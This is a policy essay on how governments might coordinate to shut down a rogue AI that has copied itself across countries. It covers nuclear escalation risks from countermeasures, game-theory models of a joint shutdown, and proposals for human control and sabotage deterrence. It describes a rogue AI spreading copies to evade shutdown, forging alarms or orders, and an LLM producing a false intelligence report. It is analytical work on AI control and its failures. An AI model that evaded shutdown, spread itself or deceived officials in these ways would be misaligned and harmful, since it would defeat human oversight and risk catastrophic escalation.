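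Two international groups formed after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network collects observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, whose members include the American, Russian, Chinese and European space agencies, advises on how to respond. Neither can order anything, but they have agreed on a set of thresholds, which AI incident channels lack. The network issues a warning if an object more than about 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.

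In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, and the network sent its notice. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero as astronomers made more observations. No government had to decide anything, and the warning caused no crisis between states. Officials knew beforehand what the number meant and who would publish it.

It is harder to say who could authorise the use of a nuclear device. Lawyers advising the planning group reviewed the options in 2020. The test ban treaty is an obstacle, though the Security Council could in principle approve an exception. A state that acted without approval could plead necessity, but it is uncertain whether that defence would succeed. The legal position on a rogue AI is similar, and nobody has settled the question in either field.

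Suspicion has also been a problem. During talks on a complete nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which some Chinese scientists said could be used against asteroids. Other governments feared the exemption would be a cover for weapons tests, and China gave up the demand in 1996. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A hunter/killer AI raises a similar worry, that it might delete more than its target.

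An incomplete response to an asteroid or a rogue AI can move the danger to someone else. Pushing an asteroid too weakly could shift the impact from one country to another, and shutting down an AI in two countries could drive its copies into a third. The country that would bear the new risk has a strong claim to a say in the decision.

Asteroids are a much easier problem. Their orbits usually give years of warning, and any country with good telescopes can check the calculation. Nobody makes or owns an asteroid, and deflecting one doesn't require interfering with buildings in another state. Since governments have not decided in more than a decade who could authorise using a nuclear device against an asteroid, they would be unlikely to settle the same question for a rogue AI within hours. Their success with thresholds and warnings for asteroids is more encouraging, because it didn't require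 anyone to give up authority.

### The servers in India

In the hypothetical emergency, the copies in India that American companies cannot switch off from abroad are on Indian-owned servers.

India has the legal tools to deal with servers running a rogue AI. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, can give directions to data centres, and since 2022 it has required companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. The home ministry can suspend telecom services. The prime minister leads both the cabinet and the Political Council that controls nuclear weapons, so one person could approve isolating the servers and make sure the armed forces knew why. The prime minister would also have to deal with blackouts and with generals worried about Pakistan at the same time.

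If the United States and China had no plan with India, they could only consult it and hope it cooperated. The Indian government would want evidence that the servers were infected, and CERT-In could check the fingerprint against its own copy of the disk. The government would probably not follow Washington's lead, given its long insistence on making its own decisions, and certainly not Beijing's, since the two countries have a disputed border and fought a deadly clash in 2020. A Security Council order would bind India, but China has a veto on the Council and India has no permanent seat, which Indian leaders have complained about for decades.

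Suppose India hesitated for a day and American hackers deleted the copies without its permission. The United States could plead necessity, but Indian lawyers would reply that it had other options, since India was still considering the request, and that an American company had caused the danger. India might also discover the intrusion before the United States explained it. The deletion would achieve little if the hackers missed a few copies, and India would have good reason to stop sharing its records with the investigators.

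An arrangement made in advance could be modest. India, the United States and China would each name an official with written authority to isolate a data centre for twelve hours once a signed warning arrived and local engineers had confirmed the fingerprint. The official in Delhi would answer only to the Indian government, and the order would lapse unless Indian ministers renewed it. India would keep its authority over its servers, and the other two governments would know whom to call.

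## How countermeasures could set off a nuclear crisis

Most countermeasures would have effects that foreign armed forces could detect but not explain, and some of those forces constantly watch for a nuclear attack. For example, if India isolated its servers, it could alarm Pakistan even if it followed its own laws.

Suppose that in the hypothetical emergency, Russia's missile-warning network is the one that has stopped receiving part of its data. Russia has no copies of the AI and no channel for communicating about AI incidents, so its officers will have incomplete data and no explanation for whatever the United States, China and India do next.

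| Event | What a foreign officer might see | Rough time to react | What could stop the escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEMP burst or missile launch | A hot rocket engine on satellite, then a track on radar | 30 minutes from another continent, 15 or fewer from a nearby submarine | A flight path that leads away, or a believable notice |
| Network or power cuts | Warning data that arrive late or stop | Hours, but only minutes if an apparent launch follows | Backup links, and an explanation beforehand |
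| Automated defence hits back | A cyberattack from a rival's military network | Seconds for the machines, hours for leaders | Defences that may block but not retaliate |
| A rival exploits the confusion | Ships, aircraft or troops on the move | Hours or days | Cancelled exercises, and military networks that still work |
| The AI forges a warning or an order | A convincing alarm, phone call or command | Minutes | A second source that the AI cannot reach |

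### A missile that looks like a first strike

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack begins with a missile launch. An American missile flying from the northern plains to China would normally cross the Arctic and Russia. Russian satellites might detect its engine within a minute or so, but officers could not estimate where it was going until radars picked it up perhaps ten minutes later. That would leave President Putin about a quarter of an hour to decide whether Russia was the target.

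Vermeer thinks that even partner nations might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons, and that only communication among several governments and a credible signal of intent could prevent this. The signal would be hard to make credible, because a government planning a real first strike would also want to tell Moscow that its missiles were aimed at a rogue AI.

On 25 January 1995, Russian officers had to work out what a single rocket on their radar was. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket was bigger than any earlier research rocket from Andøya, and on radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Launching just one missile made some military sense, because a nuclear burst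 high above Russia could blind its radars before a larger attack.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff over their nuclear briefcases. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, and Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Some specialists on Russian forces think he exaggerated and doubt that he came close to ordering a launch. Relations with Washington were also fairly good at the time. Even if the danger was small, the notice failed to prevent the alarm, and the officers relaxed because of the rocket's flight path. The flight path of a missile on its way to a HEMP burst over China would not reassure them.

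### Warning systems that go blank

Governments are much more likely to cut networks than to fire missiles, but cutting networks can cause alarm too. On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters in Nebraska that controlled America's nuclear bombers lost contact with the warning centre in Colorado and a radar base in Greenland at the same moment. The lines supposedly followed separate routes, so officers could think of few explanations other than a Soviet attack. Bomber crews across the country prepared to take off. A bomber already flying near Greenland radioed the radar base and confirmed that it was still there. All the lines had passed through one telephone relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

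Nuclear forces depend on satellites, bases and networks that also serve conventional forces or civilians, an overlap specialists call entanglement. Damage to a shared system can therefore disable both. The American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also track conventional ones, and the satellites that carry nuclear orders also carry ordinary military messages. China's DF-26 missile can take a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy attacking a DF-26 base might not know whether it was hitting nuclear or conventional missiles.

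Jiang (2026), a policy brief, examines how AI adds to the existing entanglement in space and cyberspace. It cites China's accusation in October 2025 that American hackers had broken into its national time centre. Phone networks, banks, power grids and armed forces all need the precise time that the centre distributes. Engineers who isolated it to keep out a rogue AI could accidentally disrupt military communications. Both countries have worried about this problem for some time. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) brought together American and Chinese researchers, including one from the Chinese army's National Defense University, to study cyber threats to nuclear command and control.

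Such an accident could meet a condition that governments have publicly set for considering the use of nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine lists an attack on facilities that its nuclear forces need in order to respond as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. A 2018 American policy review treated attacks on US warning and command systems in much the same way, and neither document requires the attack to be nuclear.

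Governments have been more restrained in practice. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia kept the war conventional. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) says that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, which ended in a ceasefire. But Moscow and Islamabad knew who had attacked them and roughly why, whereas Russian officers in the hypothetical emergency would know neither.

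A blackout also removes the best protection against false alarms, which is to compare two different kinds of sensor. Suppose that on a chaotic day the satellites have a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm, and so do the radars. If their faults are independent, the chance that both raise one is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

If a network cut removes the radar data, officers have to judge a warning from satellite data alone, and a false alarm they can't rule out becomes a hundred times as likely.

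Stanislav Petrov was in a similar position on 26 September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible. Petrov had a few minutes to report. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. Investigators found that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

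Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. But an officer in the hypothetical emergency would have fewer reasons to doubt an alarm, because a radar screen showing no missiles is reassuring only if the radar is working.

### Automated defences

Suppose each country releases its own AI to delete copies of the rogue one, and the American AI strays onto a Chinese military network. A Chinese defensive program detects the intrusion and automatically disables the server it came from, which belongs to the US military. An American program responds in the same way. Within a minute, both militaries have lost equipment, and each side's records seem to show that the other started it.

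Adding a human supervisor may not help if the supervisor has only seconds to decide and no information beyond what the system provides. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado returning to base for an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on board. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter. Both aircraft were on the Patriot crews' own side, and governments would probably be slower to accept a rival's claim that such a shootdown was a mistake.

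Without an agreement, each country could still reduce this danger by letting its automated defences block traffic and isolate its own machines, but never attack anyone else's. It would lose little, since hitting back at a rented or hijacked server rarely stops the attacker.

### Suspicious movements and forged messages

A rival could use the blackouts to seize an island or move troops, and even innocent movements would look suspicious. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, Washington received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and the Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together, these looked like the start of a Soviet offensive. As the story is usually told, the aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president home, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a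 planned exercise.

Governments therefore have good reason to cancel exercises during an AI emergency and to announce that they have. They should also keep their military networks running while they isolate commercial ones, because a rival is less likely to attempt a surprise attack on armed forces that can still see and communicate.

Forged messages leave leaders less time. In November 2008, just after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a threatening call from a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert for about a day. The hoaxer needed only a phone and a plausible manner, but an AI could also imitate the minister's voice, call several officials at once, and release a matching video.

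Faking a missile attack would be harder, because the AI would have to produce matching false readings from satellites and radars. It might instead attack the computers that display their data. In June 1980 a faulty chip made screens at American command posts show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked with the warning sites, which had detected nothing. That check works only if officers can reach the warning sites without going through the same computers.

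An AI would find it hardest to forge a launch order, because the codes that authenticate American orders are on sealed cards in safes, unconnected to any network. The more plausible danger is that a false alarm misleads a president into giving a genuine order.

### How AI could mislead the people in charge

An AI system can mislead a leader without being rogue or obviously malfunctioning. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do this by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information.

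The psychologist Paul Slovic has long studied one of those blind spots, which he calls psychic numbing, where people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In an experiment he helped run in the 1990s, volunteers valued a programme to save 4,500 refugees less when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. A military AI that listed options by expected deaths could make this worse. Two million and three million deaths would be just two figures in a table, and a tired president might give more weight to each option's chance of success.

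Kimball also raises automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Commanders might receive a list of responses written by an algorithm and never think of an option missing from it, such as waiting.

American forces had a scare of this kind in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but did not board it. The account rests on four anonymous sources (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

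Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers this a more serious danger than the rogue AI that the technology industry worries about. The title slightly overstates the incident, since boarding a cargo ship would have been several steps short of war. But a chatbot's confident mistake got past an analyst and into military planning, and during an AI emergency analysts would have many more such reports and much less time to check them.

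Fast decisions may add to the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one of whom argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. American defence policy, however, is moving towards faster decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war anytime soon. This is closer to Slovic and Lin's account than the two titles suggest, because in both a person would make the fatal decision.

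### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

American and Chinese specialists have discussed these dangers since October 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The dialogue has had 14 rounds, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The participants don't speak for their governments, but their work informs official talks.

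Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, looked for rules on both what starts an AI-driven military crisis and how states respond to one. Xiao, in a reply also called *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, welcomed Sisson's idea of ranking the risks in a hierarchy and asked for red lines that both countries recognise. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. AsiaOne reported four main proposals from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that month:

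- **Human control of cyberattacks.** Only people could start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Sisson's reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell this from a deliberate attack.
- **Explicit red lines.** AI could not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.
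- **A shared definition of meaningful human control.** Both countries' promises would then mean the same thing.
- **A military hotline for AI incidents.** If one country's AI did something strange, its government could quickly explain that this was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials did not yet know the cause.

A rogue AI would ignore all of these rules, but they could still help investigators. If Beijing had good reason to believe that the US military never used AI to attack nuclear command systems, an AI found in those systems would be more likely to be rogue. The first two proposals would do less to limit attacks that people order. Sisson's wording would let an American officer personally launch a hunter/killer AI against Chinese servers, and the officer might be unable to control where it went afterwards.

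The definition may be the hardest part to agree on. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but what is appropriate depends on the case. In 2018 China proposed banning only autonomous weapons with several extreme features, including being impossible to switch off once started, which would have allowed almost any real weapon. A useful definition would have to specify how long a person has to decide, what independent information they see, and whether they can stop the attack later.

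The hotline would be too slow to interrupt an exchange between automated defences. If someone answered, though, a call could still reach the generals before they decided how to respond.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both sides should consider AI's possible benefits. An official Chinese paper from 2021, quoted by Lonergan, did warn that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported them.

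### Advance notice of launches

Governments already warn each other about some missile launches. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending them. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to tell each other about launches in each other's direction, and extended the agreement for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests since 2005.

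The United States and China have no such treaty, although China gave Washington some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

These agreements work for tests because governments plan them weeks ahead. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew into Pakistan and crashed. The 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, and nobody can announce an accident in advance. But India could have called Pakistan at once on the military line. It gave its public explanation two days later. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

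In the hypothetical emergency, Washington could postpone every rocket launch and tell Moscow, Beijing and Delhi. This might be the most useful notice to give, because American companies launch rockets several times a week, mostly to put satellites into orbit, and Russian officers missing half their data could easily misjudge one. Any rocket that appeared after the notice would be more alarming, so the ban would have to cover private companies as well as the armed forces. Each government should also ask the others to confirm that the notice has reached their radar crews, a step that was missing in 1995.

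### Lower alert levels and protected lines

The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. If leaders believe an incoming attack will destroy such missiles, they feel pressure to launch them before it arrives. Kimball wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to stop AI-enabled actions from leading towards nuclear use.

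Governments have lowered alert levels quickly before. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were due for retirement, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. But the Cold War was ending then, and Russian generals would be unlikely to agree to make their missiles slower to launch in the middle of unexplained blackouts. Even if they agreed, Washington could not check that they had done it. If both sides later suspected a trick, they might race to make their weapons ready again.

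A more realistic rule would be to leave alert levels where they are. The United States could keep its bombers parked and its submarines on their usual patrols, and tell Russia before changing either. Russia could check the bombers by satellite, but not the submarines. The rule would be easier for China and India to follow, because they have traditionally stored many of their warheads away from their missiles. China, however, now seems to be keeping more of its force ready.

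Any of these messages would need a line that survives both the AI and the countermeasures. The Federation of American Scientists mentions CATALINK, a proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology for a simple crisis line that would keep working when ordinary networks fail. Such a line could be very slow, and that would be an advantage. At 9,600 bits per second, a page of text takes a few seconds to send. A rogue AI that tried to copy a terabyte of its weights through the same line would need:

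8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 9,600 bits per second ≈ 26 years

The AI could still send a short instruction or a malicious program, so the terminals should only display text and never run anything they receive. Every shutdown plan would also need a list of circuits that engineers must leave alone, including the crisis lines, the links to warning sensors and the power supply for both. Armed forces would be reluctant to give that list to civilian companies, because an enemy who obtained it would know what to attack.

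### The Year 2000 centre

In the winter of 1999–2000, American and Russian officers watched missile-warning data together to guard against a software fault. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the machines would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. A warning computer might go blank or show an attack that wasn't happening. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to share warning data, and their defence ministries then planned a temporary centre for the new year.

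The plan almost collapsed in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia and Russia suspended military cooperation, including work on the Year 2000 computer problem. Russia resumed cooperation after the war, and the American and Russian defence ministers signed an agreement in September. About twenty Russian officers arrived in Colorado in late December, and the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened at Peterson Air Force Base.

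Officers from both countries sat side by side, day and night, watching screens that showed launches detected by American sensors. The Russians had direct telephone lines to their command centre in Moscow. If a Russian computer had reported a missile, Moscow could have asked its officers in Colorado whether the Americans saw it too. The Americans could have asked the Russians the same question after an alarm of their own.

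On 31 December, Yeltsin resigned and handed his nuclear briefcase to Vladimir Putin. Russian forces also fired three short-range missiles in the war in Chechnya, which American sensors detected and the officers could identify. For several hours, the date change disabled a system that processed American spy satellite data, but it did not disable the missile-warning network. The centre closed in mid-January without having to stop a false alarm, so nobody knows how it would have handled one.

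In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center, where both countries would supply data. It was supposed to begin work the following year. Negotiators argued over who would pay taxes on the American equipment and who would be liable for accidents, while relations worsened over missile defence. Later presidents revived the idea several times, but the centre never opened.

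In the hypothetical emergency, a centre like it would let Russian officers who had lost part of their own data use American data instead. They would have some reason to distrust data from the country they suspected, but they could compare it with data from the Russian sensors that still worked. If the two agreed wherever they overlapped, the Americans would be less likely to be faking the rest. Chinese data would allow another check, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system.

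Nobody could set up such a room during the emergency. The temporary centre began work more than a year after the first agreement, with a war in between, even though its planners knew from the start which night they were preparing for.

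## Why states that share the danger may still refuse to cooperate

In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open a warning centre in Moscow that would have made both countries safer, but they never opened it. A joint shutdown against a rogue AI would be harder to arrange, because each government would have to take a very expensive step before knowing whether the others were doing the same.

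### The shutdown game

Game theorists analyse such choices by assigning each side a number, called a payoff, for every possible outcome. Suppose that in the hypothetical emergency the United States and China must each decide whether to shut down its own data centres, and neither can see the other's decision until later.

| | China shuts down | China keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shuts down** | 10 each | United States −5, China 4 |
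| **United States keeps running** | United States 4, China −5 | 0 each |

If both countries shut down, they stop the AI. If neither does, it keeps spreading, and that outcome is scored as zero. A country that shuts down alone loses much of its economy for a while and still has the AI to deal with. The other country keeps its economy going and gains a little on its rival.

If the United States thinks that China will shut down with probability p, its average payoffs are:

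Shut down: 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Keep running: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Shutting down pays if 15p − 5 is more than 4p, so p has to be above 5/11, or about 45%.

China faces the same calculation. If each government is fairly confident that the other will shut down its systems, both do. If both seriously doubt it, both keep their systems running, and neither has made a mistake given what it believed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

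Promises are of limited help, because China does better if the United States shuts down, whatever China does (10 instead of −5, or 4 instead of 0). Chinese officials would therefore promise to shut down even if they planned not to, and American officials would know this. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

Now take a government that doubts the AI is dangerous and badly wants to lead in the technology. It would see its rival's shutdown as an opportunity, so its payoff for running alone might be 12 instead of 4. Shutting down then pays only if:

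15p − 5 > 12p, so p > 5/3

No probability can be higher than 1, so this government keeps running even if it is certain that the other will shut down. If both governments reason this way, both get 0 when they could have had 10, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma. Between the two versions, the confidence a government needs rises quickly. It needs 63% if running alone is worth 7 and 83% if it is worth 9, and no level of confidence is enough if it is worth 10 or more.

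A single state that doubts the danger can ruin cooperation. If Washington believes that Beijing will keep running whatever happens, Washington will keep running too, however seriously it takes the danger. Cooperation can fail even if Beijing takes the danger seriously, as long as Washington thinks there is more than a 55% chance that it doesn't.

More states make this harder. If all nine nuclear-armed states have to shut down, each is 95% reliable, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them comply is:

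0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

Each state's choice depends on whether the other eight all comply. The chance that they do is 66%, which is above the 45% threshold. If each were only 90% reliable, that chance would fall to 43%, and a state with the original payoffs would do better to keep running. A small loss of trust in every state could therefore end the effort.

The model is highly simplified, and its payoffs are invented. No government could measure its own payoffs with any precision. Some of the nine states have few AI chips, so their refusal would matter less than that of the United States, although even a few chips can run a copy of the AI. The model also treats each country as one person making one choice. In practice, leaders may order a shutdown that companies carry out badly, or they may exempt the armed forces. Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect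 to be punished for it later.

### What governments said in 2026

American and Chinese statements from 2026 do not fit either version of the game neatly. President Trump's statements have varied the most. After visiting Beijing in May, he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", and then that "we want to have some guardrails". The transcript is in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these posts with his Treasury secretary's proposal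 for an incident channel, which the two governments agreed to that week.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that competition would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

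Trump's position may have changed less than his language. He has consistently opposed regulation and international bodies, but has accepted narrow deals with Xi. His officials make the same distinction. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "we totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he left room for dialogue, but told the Security Council that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

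Chinese officials have become more willing to call AI dangerous, but not to slow down at an American company's request. In September the minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). That same weekend the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. Among them was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper good governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Analyst Lian Jye Su said that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International, *Does China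 agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

Beijing worries that safety will become a pretext for keeping technology from China. In July the foreign ministry said it strongly opposed technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, later warned against an "iron curtain" around AI, but also said China and the United States should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). The foreign minister of Pakistan, a close partner of China, made the complaint most bluntly, telling the Security Council that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg.

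Russia suspects the West of similar motives. Its deputy UN ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the Council that Western members wanted to strengthen their lead in AI and might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else (RAPSI, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, 2026). In the same speech, he called for fair access to AI for all states and for decisions by consensus. He listed timely intervention and switching systems off among acceptable forms of human control. But each state would choose its own forms, and requiring consensus would let any government block a joint plan.

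India seems to have said little in public about stopping a runaway AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a 2025 summit in Paris that the world needed shared standards to address AI's risks, and that governance also meant access for poorer countries. India has reasons to distrust safety rules written by others. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and its partners restricted nuclear exports to it for more than 30 years, and Indian officials called the treaty behind the restrictions a form of nuclear apartheid. In a rogue AI emergency, a request from Washington to switch off Indian servers would remind Indian officials of this history.

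### The race, chips and old quarrels

Leaders who think that AI will decide which country is dominant have a strong reason to keep racing to develop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a small lead could become a very large one. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, they could fit a decade of progress into a year. A country a few months ahead when this began might stay ahead indefinitely.

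Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders in an AI race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. By comparison, when the scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

Export controls make the race more bitter. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly at a meeting in Shenzhen, but the chip dispute stayed unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The controls would also make a shutdown harder, because a Chinese company that had secretly evaded them would not want to tell anyone, even its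 own government, where its chips were.

Secrecy is an obstacle even without export controls. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking one would expose the other, along with many commercial secrets. A government that admitted losing control of an AI would similarly reveal what its best systems could do and that it could not manage them.

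Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the United States and China each fear that the other will gain control of those factories. Taiwan also has data centres, and somebody would have to ask its government to shut down infected servers there. But Beijing, which claims the island, objects to official dealings with Taipei. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) notes that long-standing feuds over trade and Taiwan continued alongside the leaders' AI talks in September. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Feifei Hung points out that Taiwan has no seat in those negotiations.

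The war in Ukraine makes a shutdown riskier for Russia. If Russia cut its networks during the fighting, it could permanently lose territory, which makes the payoff for shutting down alone much worse than −5. Russian officers might also suspect that Ukraine or its Western suppliers had invented the emergency.

The war also started with a broken promise. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. In 2018 President Trump also withdrew the United States from a nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Governments therefore have plenty of reasons to doubt that others will keep their word. But some modest agreements have lasted through very bad relations. In 1972 the American and Soviet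 navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from harassing each other, and they kept meeting to discuss those rules for the rest of the Cold War. Both navies had sailors at risk every day, and the agreement didn't require either navy to give up any ships.

Leaders also have to persuade people at home. In Washington, the Treasury has led the AI talks with China while the Commerce Department restricts chips, and Bessent has had to play down differences with the commerce secretary. Lizzi Lee, another DigiChina contributor, describes a similar split in Beijing between security hawks, who distrust American chips, and officials who want them for Chinese AI companies. A successful shutdown would also be hard to defend afterwards, because voters would see the closed banks and spoiled medicine but not the disaster it prevented. Many people called the Year 2000 bug repairs a waste of money because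 so little had gone wrong.

### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that relies on fear rather than trust between governments to overcome these obstacles. In their view, a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it lost control of the system or kept control and could dominate them. The rivals would therefore wreck the project before it was finished. Once every government understands this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

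The threats would escalate in steps. Spies would first read a developer's messages, and agents would then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. Developers could not easily protect themselves. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and its staff could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, governments would make these steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary online service by mistake.

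The strategy's great strength is that it could work on a government that doubts the danger and only wants the lead. Suppose running alone is worth 12 to such a government, but its rivals have a two in three chance of reducing that to nothing. On average it is then worth:

12 × 1/3 = 4

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt again, and 45% confidence in the other side is enough.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to succeed could attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that inspections reduce such mistakes and that agreed steps keep sabotage from being misread. But some of the attacks they recommend work because the victim may take them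 for ordinary bugs, which makes them poor warnings. Attacking openly invites retaliation. The reply seems more convincing as a defense of threatening sabotage, which may discourage a reckless project, than of carrying it out.

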